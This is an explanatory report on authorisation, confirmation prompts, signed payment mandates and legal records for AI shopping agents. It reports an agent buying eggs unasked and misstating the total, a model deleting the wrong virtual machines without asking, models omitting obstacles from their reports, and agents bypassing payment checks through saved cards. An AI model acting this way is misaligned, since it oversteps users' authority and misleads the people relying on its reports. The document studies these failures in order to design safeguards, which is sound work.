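If the agent asks before each leg, the traveller approves $620 for the flight, then $540 for the room, then $210 for the car. She can catch a wrong date or price each time. But she approves the flight before the agent has tried to book the car, so when the car request times out, giving up on the trip still costs her $710. She is in the same position as in the original story, except that she has now approved every step.

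The agent could instead ask once, just before the first purchase that she can't undo. This works best if the agent leaves that purchase until last. It books the room, requests the car, gets the timeout and then shows her something like this, assuming that the car company charges nothing for cancelling:

| Booking | Status | Price | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Booked | $540 | $90 |
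| Car | No reply, so the company may or may not have taken the booking | $210 | $0 |
| Flight | Not yet bought | $620 | $620 once bought |
| Whole trip | Waiting for approval | $1,370, or $1,160 without the car | $90 now, $710 after buying the flight |

She can now cancel at a cost of $90, wait for news of the car, or decide to manage without one. If the agent had planned to buy the flight first, its single prompt would have come before it booked anything. She would have seen the planned total and the refund terms, but she couldn't have known that the car request would time out.

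The agent can also ask after a fault. If it has already bought the flight, asking can't recover the fare, but it can stop the agent from booking a second car. In Li's tests, agents tended to turn to a human when they had no way to check what had happened. A late commit is more dangerous because the agent can check, finds no booking yet and sees no reason to ask.

If the agent asks "The car booking failed. Try again?", the traveller will probably agree. If the original request then goes through, she will have two cars and will have approved the second herself. To be accurate, the agent would have to warn her that the first booking may still appear and that another could put her over her limit. But if she goes ahead after that warning, she has knowingly taken the risk, which makes it harder to plead mistake later. The agent should therefore offer to wait or contact the car company before it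 offers to book again.

The language model shouldn't compose this screen from memory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that these newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. The software around the model can instead fill in the screen from the companies' replies and a log of unanswered requests. That software also has to keep running if the agent crashes, because the agent can then no longer ask for confirmation.

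### The $31 eggs

In 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged in to grocery delivery services so it could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 without asking. Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the bill to $31.43. The user, Fowler, found out from an alert on his phone. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, so even a confirmation screen based on its own reading of the checkout page might have misled him.

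OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. He had asked only for a search, so he could argue that Operator had no authority to buy. But Instacart had received an ordinary order from his account, paid for with his saved card.

Later that year, OpenAI reported that a new model behind Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of its test cases, up from 92% with the previous model. The new model asked before every financial transaction in the test.

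### What newer agents do

More recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI tested its models on tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be completed safely. The models did the tasks with and without a *confirmation policy*, written instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval.

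The table gives the rate of unauthorised transactions.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The instructions helped the older models a lot, cutting Sol's rate by about four-fifths. They helped Astra less because it was already much more careful without them. With the policy, which users get by default, Astra was only slightly better than Terra.

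OpenAI chose hard cases, so 4.3% isn't the rate in everyday shopping. The figures count transactions that nobody authorised, not how often the models asked, so a model that asked needlessly before every click could score very well.

A written policy works only when the model follows it. A payment system can be stricter by withholding money until the user approves. ChatGPT Wallet currently does this with a security check on each purchase, but the check covers only payments made through the wallet. An agent can bypass it by using a card saved with a shop, like Fowler's at Instacart.

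### How closely people read

The best evidence on how people respond to confirmation prompts comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

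Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to describe a clearly dangerous command, and the testers didn't know this was the point of the study. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

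Shoppers may do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, and because a price is easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is a warning to anyone designing an agent that asks about every small purchase. If shoppers were no better than these testers, a confirmation screen would stop about one wrong purchase in seven, and the buyer would have approved the other six.

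The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A similar check on purchases might catch a second ticket for the same passenger, but it couldn't determine which week the traveller wants if she never said. OpenAI tested a reviewer of this kind on unapproved spending and other forbidden actions, and the reviewer did slightly worse where the user's permission was ambiguous.

An automated check may also be legally safer for the user. It gives her no chance to correct an error herself, so it probably leaves intact any right she has under section 10(2).

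### When an approval goes stale

Suppose the agent asks for approval at 9 a.m. and the traveller answers at noon. By then the fare has risen from $620 to $700. The trip would now cost $1,450, so her $1,500 limit wouldn't stop the purchase. Or the hotel may still charge $540 but have only non-refundable rooms left, so cancelling would cost her $540 instead of $90.

The agent might also substitute another flight if the approved one has sold out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a similar case. A user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some of the user's work may have been lost.

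After a restart, the agent may find "user approved flight, $620" in its log but no record that it has already used that approval, and so buy a second ticket.

OpenAI has tested how well its always-on agents, called dots, adapt when their permissions or instructions change partway through a task. The agents passed 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed a permission. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. An agent that failed 10% of the time would still pass all 17 about one time in six.

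The results were worse when dots had to infer changes in their authority across a series of tasks. OpenAI flagged moderate overreach in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. An agent that handles a user's shopping for months will have many more old permissions to confuse.

It is safer to store the approval outside the model and tie it to exact terms. For the flight, the record could contain:

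- the airline, flight number, date and passenger;
- a maximum price of $620, including fees;
- the refund terms the traveller saw;
- permission for one purchase, with its idempotency key;
- an expiry time, such as 15 minutes after she approved.

Just before paying, the software compares the airline's final offer with this record. If the fare has fallen to $600, the purchase can go ahead. If the price has risen or the terms have worsened, the software asks her again.

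The agent marks the traveller's approval as used before it sends the order. If it then crashes, it can use that approval only to repeat the same order with the same idempotency key. If the airline doesn't accept these keys, the agent has to find out whether the order went through or ask the traveller again.

An expiry time on an approval doesn't recall an order the agent has already sent. If the agent sends the order at 9:14 and the approval expires at 9:15, the airline could still issue the ticket at 9:20 unless it can see the expiry time and checks it. A short expiry time also means more prompts for anyone who is slow to answer.

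### Asking less often

The strongest argument against frequent confirmation is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them or turn them off, which can remove the protection the prompts are meant to provide. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A traveller who turns off prompts because her agent keeps asking about bus tickets won't see the one about a $620 flight either.

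Frequent prompts also make an agent less useful. Fowler counted Operator's constant pauses to ask for information among its biggest limitations. An agent that stops overnight to ask about a $12 train ticket may lose the cheap room it was going to book next. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted its automated check, users completed about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

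These are good reasons to ask less often, but they don't justify never asking. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans it showed them. Closer attention to plans may not explain the whole difference, since plans probably contain more to disagree with. Still, people clearly do push back when asked about a decision they care about.

The prompts should therefore depend on how much the user could lose. If the agent asked about every booking priced over $100, the traveller would see three prompts, which is too many. She would see only one, for the flight, if it asked when cancelling would cost more than $100. The hotel would cost $90 to cancel and the car nothing, so a message with a cancel button after each of those bookings would be enough. She would still need to read the messages, because a merchant could treat her silence as approval.

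The agent should add up these possible losses over the whole task. Otherwise, with a $100 threshold, it could make the same $90 mistake ten times without asking. It should also ask before buying anything if the user requested only a search, since the threshold alone would not have prevented the $31.43 purchase of Fowler's eggs.

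## Limiting what the agent may do, and letting others see the limit

A spending limit keeps working after the traveller has stopped reading confirmation screens. How much it protects her depends on who enforces it.

If she wants to stop the agent from booking a second flight, she can tell it to buy only one ticket, but the language model may misread the instruction, lose it in a long conversation or follow an attacker's hidden text instead. The software around the model can enforce the limit more reliably by blocking a second order, although the agent could get around this by opening a browser and using a saved card. She can also put the limit where the bank or the airline can check it, for example in a signed permission to buy one seat.

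A limit affects the agent's apparent authority only if the airline can check it, because apparent authority depends on what the airline may reasonably believe. If the airline receives a permission that covers one seat and sells the agent two, it will struggle to argue that the agent seemed entitled to buy both. A limit that only the bank can check may stop the payment, but the airline learns only that the bank declined the card.

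Visible limits also help merchants. If an order falls within limits that the traveller signed, she will find it harder to disown.

### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, now hosts its development. AP2 uses *mandates*, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating a language model, so ordinary code has to make every check.

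The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for each purchase. The *checkout mandate* goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. The *payment mandate* goes to the companies that handle the money. If the traveller is present, she buys the hotel room like this:

1. The hotel prepares a checkout with the room, price and terms, and signs it.
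2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model. The traveller reads them and approves, perhaps with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface creates both mandates. Each contains the same *hash* of the hotel's checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
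5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks that the mandate matches its checkout, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt that records success or an error.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign instead of the traveller once she has approved. The hotel then has the provider's word that she agreed, which is weaker evidence than her own signature if the provider's software is in dispute.

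The card network may receive the payment mandate, which contains the merchant, the amount, the card and the hash. The mandate omits the basket to protect the user's privacy. The network can refuse a payment of $700 when the limit is $650, but it can't tell whether the ticket is for the right day.

#### When the user is away

If the traveller won't be available to approve the final purchase, she signs *open* mandates in advance. These contain her conditions instead of a finished order, and the agent's public key so that others can verify its signature. When the agent finds something that meets the conditions, it signs *closed* mandates for that specific order and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the conditions on the goods, and the payment companies check the conditions on the money.

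In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user gives an agent one hour to buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200. If a merchant can't tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order herself. A merchant must also reject any condition it doesn't recognise.

An agent can't use an open mandate for another checkout until it has received a signed rejection of the last one. This rule is sensible when a reply is lost, because silence doesn't count as a rejection. The rule seems to let the agent resend the same order, since its stated purpose is to stop one mandate from approving several different checkouts. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates, the resent order would also have an idempotency key.

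However, the agent's own software has to follow this rule. Credential providers and networks *may* refuse a second use of the mandate, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

### Tokens that limit a single purchase

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes the protocol as an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. The protocol puts its limits mainly in the payment token, which works for one purchase from one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. A car company with a $210 token can't charge $420. But the token doesn't record the traveller's $1,500 budget or that she wants only one car, so a second checkout with a second token looks normal.

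ChatGPT Wallet uses tokens from the card networks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that each token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so the merchant can process it like an ordinary card. The wallet also records what the user approved.

The table compares how the three schemes deal with interrupted purchases.

| Problem | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | ChatGPT Wallet |
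|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying after a lost reply | No new checkout under the same open mandate without a signed rejection | Idempotency key is optional, but a merchant refuses to complete the same session twice | A new purchase needs a new approval |
| Only part of the task succeeds | Checks each merchant's basket separately | Each session covers one merchant | Each purchase is separate |
| Cancelling | Left to the shopping protocol that carries the mandates | The agent can cancel a session before it completes, and the merchant's terms apply afterwards | The merchant handles returns |
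| Expiry | Recommended to be as short as the task allows for open mandates, and optional for closed ones | The token has an expiry time | The token has an expiry date |

None of them can hold the airline's sale open until the hotel and the car company accept.

*Protocol Deep Dive* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for merchants to verify that a web request comes from a genuine agent. That might persuade an airline to let the agent use its site, but it doesn't establish what the traveller authorised.

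The card networks are working on that too. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has drafted a framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

### A mandate for the trip

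Suppose the traveller gives her agent these instructions before she leaves for work:

> Book one seat on a suitable flight, a hotel room I can cancel for $90 or less, and a hire car. Spend no more than $1,500 in total. This permission ends in one hour. Book all three or none.

AP2 can carry some of this better than the rest.

| Instruction | How AP2 could express it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
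| One flight | A list of acceptable flights, with a quantity of one | The airline |
| A hotel room she can cancel | A list containing only refundable rates | The hotel |
| At most $1,500 in total | A separate cap for each leg, such as $650, $600 and $250 | The payment companies |
| One hour | An expiry time on each mandate | Every company that receives one |
| All three or none | No standard condition | Nobody |

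The total is awkward because AP2's condition for an overall budget applies to repeated payments under one payment mandate, and an open payment mandate has to refer to one open checkout mandate. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a mandate that lists required items can't be split across several checkouts. The traveller therefore needs a pair of mandates for each company and has to divide her budget beforehand. If the fare rises to $700, the flight purchase fails, even though the trip would cost only $1,450. She could probably get a single budget by leaving out the list of items, but then the mandate would no longer limit her to one flight.

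An "all three or none" condition is even harder to check. The airline would need to know what the hotel and the car company had done, but AP2 is designed to show each company only what it needs to check its own sale.

Developers can add conditions to AP2, so they could require the agent to show the airline signed receipts proving that the hotel and car bookings succeeded. The agent would then have to buy the non-refundable flight last, and the airline could enforce that order even if the agent's software failed. If the flight booking then failed, the traveller would lose $90 on the hotel. But an airline that doesn't yet support this condition has to reject any mandate that contains it.

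With only the standard conditions, the mandate would have these effects.

| What goes wrong | Does the mandate stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the flight but finds no hotel | No | The flight meets every condition the airline can check |
| The agent orders the flight twice after a lost reply | Only if its software or a payment company tracks earlier use | Each order is within the $650 cap |
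| The network delivers one order twice | Probably | Both copies refer to the same checkout |
| The agent books the wrong week | Only if the approved item includes the dates | One room code may cover every week |
| The car order takes effect after the hour ends | Yes, if the order has an expiry time and the company checks it before booking | The permission has ended |
| The car company's reply never arrives | No | A limit on buying doesn't reveal what happened |

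In the original story, every purchase would have passed, and giving up on the trip would still cost the traveller at least $710.

Expiry can set an upper limit on delay, which, as Li noted, few services publish. If a closed mandate expires two minutes after the agent sends it, the agent can wait two minutes, allow for the time a new booking takes to appear, and then check whether the booking exists. This works only if the car company also refuses to complete a booking after the deadline. If the company checks the mandate when the order arrives but takes five minutes to process the order, the booking can still appear after the agent has checked.

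### What the agent may still do after a crash

A restarted agent may still hold a valid mandate that it has already used. Under AP2, the agent is expected to store each mandate with its receipt and reduce what it may still buy. If a crash destroys the receipts but not the agent's signing key, the agent can sign another flight order under the same open mandate. If the key is lost too, the agent can't use the mandate, and the traveller has to approve a new one. It is safer to store the key and the receipts together, so that the agent can't lose the record of what it has bought and still be able to buy.

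A company outside the agent could do the counting, but some such companies don't yet. Farigate, which sells software for checking AP2 mandates, records limits on total spending and repeat use but doesn't yet enforce them. A merchant or bank that relies on such software could therefore approve a payment that takes the user over a budget she signed.

Orders with unknown outcomes should also count against the agent's budget. The payments company Dakota subtracts scheduled payments from an agent's remaining budget before the money moves. The traveller's agent could treat the unconfirmed car booking the same way. Of her $1,500, it has spent $620 on the flight and $540 on the hotel, and it sets aside $210 for the car. That leaves $130, so the software would block a second $210 car booking until the outcome of the first was known.

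An expiring mandate can also leave a trip half-booked. If the agent buys the flight, crashes and restarts after the hour is up, it no longer has permission to book the hotel. It should ask for a new mandate instead of treating the unfinished trip as permission to continue. The traveller might still want it to cancel a booking before a fee goes up, so she could let its authority to cancel last longer than its authority to buy.

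She may also want to revoke a mandate before it expires. A company that receives a signed mandate can't tell from the document alone that she has changed her mind. In AP2, the credential provider is a good place to stop the agent because it has to approve each payment before it releases a token. If she tells the provider in time, it can refuse. A refusal won't recall a token that a merchant already holds or undo a completed sale.

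BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival proposal, criticises AP2 for having no way to revoke an agent's permission while it is running. The criticism uses terms from an earlier version of AP2, but it still has merit. Version 0.2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't define a revocation message that every merchant must check. Short expiry times are a partial substitute for revocation, and they also help legally because a merchant can't reasonably rely on a permission it can see has expired.

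### What the records have to show

If the traveller disputes the second flight, a court will need more than the airline's confirmation. Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association, and law professor David Hoffman consider such disputes in their 2026 paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. AAA-ICDR's summary of the paper, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, lists among its hard questions what happens if nobody can establish what the agent accepted, who authorised it, and which terms and legal system apply.

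McCormack and Hoffman expect courts to apply existing law, with costly and unpredictable results, unless the companies building these systems settle such matters first. McCormack's organisation sells dispute resolution, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But the cases on mistake and authority support the concern about records. The judges in *Quoine v B2C2* were dealing with predictable software, and a language model's decisions would be much harder to reconstruct without a good log.

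For the traveller's trip, the log should contain:

- her instructions, and the exact screen she approved, with the time;
- any rules that the agent's provider added;
- every order the agent sent, with its time, price and idempotency key;
- every reply, and every timeout where no reply came;
- any later change to the agent's permission, and when each company learned of it.

The timeouts matter because the agent's authority to place a second order may depend on whether it first checked for an existing booking, and the airline's records alone may not show whether it did.

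The law firm Goodwin recommends a similar approach in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It advises payment providers and merchants to keep a retrievable record of what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and on what conditions. It warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough. It also suggests defining how much discretion the agent has over anything the customer didn't specify. For this trip, that would include whether the agent may buy the flight before it has found a car.

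Merchants need these records as well, because a merchant without good evidence of authorisation can lose the money in a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that merchants will use their existing fraud controls to block agents' payments until there is an accepted way to prove authorisation.

AP2's mandates and receipts would give a court much of this evidence. The matching hashes connect the basket to the payment, so the airline can't later substitute a different order without someone noticing. But the mandates don't show why the agent chose that flight, and a receipt that never reached the agent may exist only in a merchant's or processor's files. AP2 leaves it to others to set rules for keeping and retrieving this evidence.

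Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* claims that none of more than twenty protocols for agents' purchases addresses what happens when a transaction goes wrong. That is too strong for AP2, which has error receipts and a procedure for verifying evidence in a dispute, but the paper is right that this procedure doesn't decide who should win. The project proposes that the parties record their terms permanently, in a form that neither side controls.

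Control of the log matters because the provider may be both a party to the dispute and the log's only keeper. IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, would have the user sign the agent's permissions and time window before the agent starts. The signed record would also include a hash of the provider's instructions and go into a log that allows only additions. If the provider later produced different instructions, the hash wouldn't match. Someone would still have to keep the original text, since nobody can recover it from the hash.

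### Permission to spend is not good judgement

An agent could stay within its limits, and have a perfect record to show it, yet still buy a useless trip. Wagman objects to mandates on this ground: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A signature can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood her preferences or acted in her interest.

Wagman proposes putting more of the user's intentions into the mandate, including the trade-offs she accepts and the decisions that require her approval. This would work for a rule such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", because a merchant knows its own refund terms. It is harder for "somewhere near the beach", and harder still for a preference the user hasn't thought to mention. AP2's designers claim only that the conditions limit the worst outcome even when the model chooses badly. For the traveller, that worst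 outcome is still spending $1,500 on a trip she can't use.

Wagman also worries about conflicts of interest. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through its wallet at launch, but a provider that later earned fees from hotels might steer users towards the ones that paid most, and every such booking could still satisfy the mandate. She proposes a duty of loyalty like that of financial advisers, and rules that put each loss on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

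When the card industry introduced chip cards, it made companies that hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. A similar rule for mandates could make an airline pay if it ignored a one-seat limit, and make the agent's provider pay if its software reused a mandate. The rule wouldn't settle who pays for the hotel that is too far from the beach. Wagman doubts that industry standards will settle that, because every company involved would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

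### Agreeing in advance who bears the loss

Two businesses that trade regularly can settle part of this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute is developing them with UNCITRAL and hasn't approved the May 28 working draft.

Each business accepts the legal effects of what its own system does and promises that the system's settings match the purposes and limits in the contract. The businesses can choose an exception for "unexpected outcomes", for which the draft offers three definitions.

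Suppose a furniture maker's agent orders $40,000 of timber, loses the reply and orders again. The contract allows automated orders of up to $50,000 each, and the maker has privately set its agent to order once a month.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is the second order unexpected? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Probably not, because it is below $50,000 |
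| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Arguable, since duplicate orders are a known fault |
| departs from the settings the user chose in line with the contract | Probably, because the agent ordered twice in a month |

The definition based on the user's settings is the most generous to the maker, but it lets the maker escape the contract because of a limit the timber supplier may never have seen. Writing the monthly limit into the contract, where the supplier can check it, would be fairer. The maker could then rely on the definition based on the contract's limits.

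The draft also has four options for handling an unexpected order. In one, the maker isn't bound and doesn't have to give notice. Another requires prompt notice and a joint review, and releases the maker only if the supplier agrees. A third requires notice whether the maker rejects or keeps the order, but doesn't specify what happens if the maker stays silent. The last releases the maker if it gives prompt notice, and otherwise holds it to the order.

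That last rule suits duplicate orders best. The supplier can't stop the maker from waiting a few days to see whether timber prices rise, but it can insist that by waiting the maker has lost its chance to object. The rule also gives the maker a reason to check its agent's work, which matters because agents rarely report their own duplicates. The draft's comments list data loss and corruption as possible causes of unexpected outcomes, so an order that an agent repeats after losing its records could count as one.

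These terms bind only the businesses that agree to them, so if the supplier has already bought timber from a sawmill to fill the second order, it still has to pay the sawmill. A traveller who books one flight is unlikely to have negotiated such terms with the airline. The drafters accept that consumer contracts would need different wording because of the law on unfair terms.
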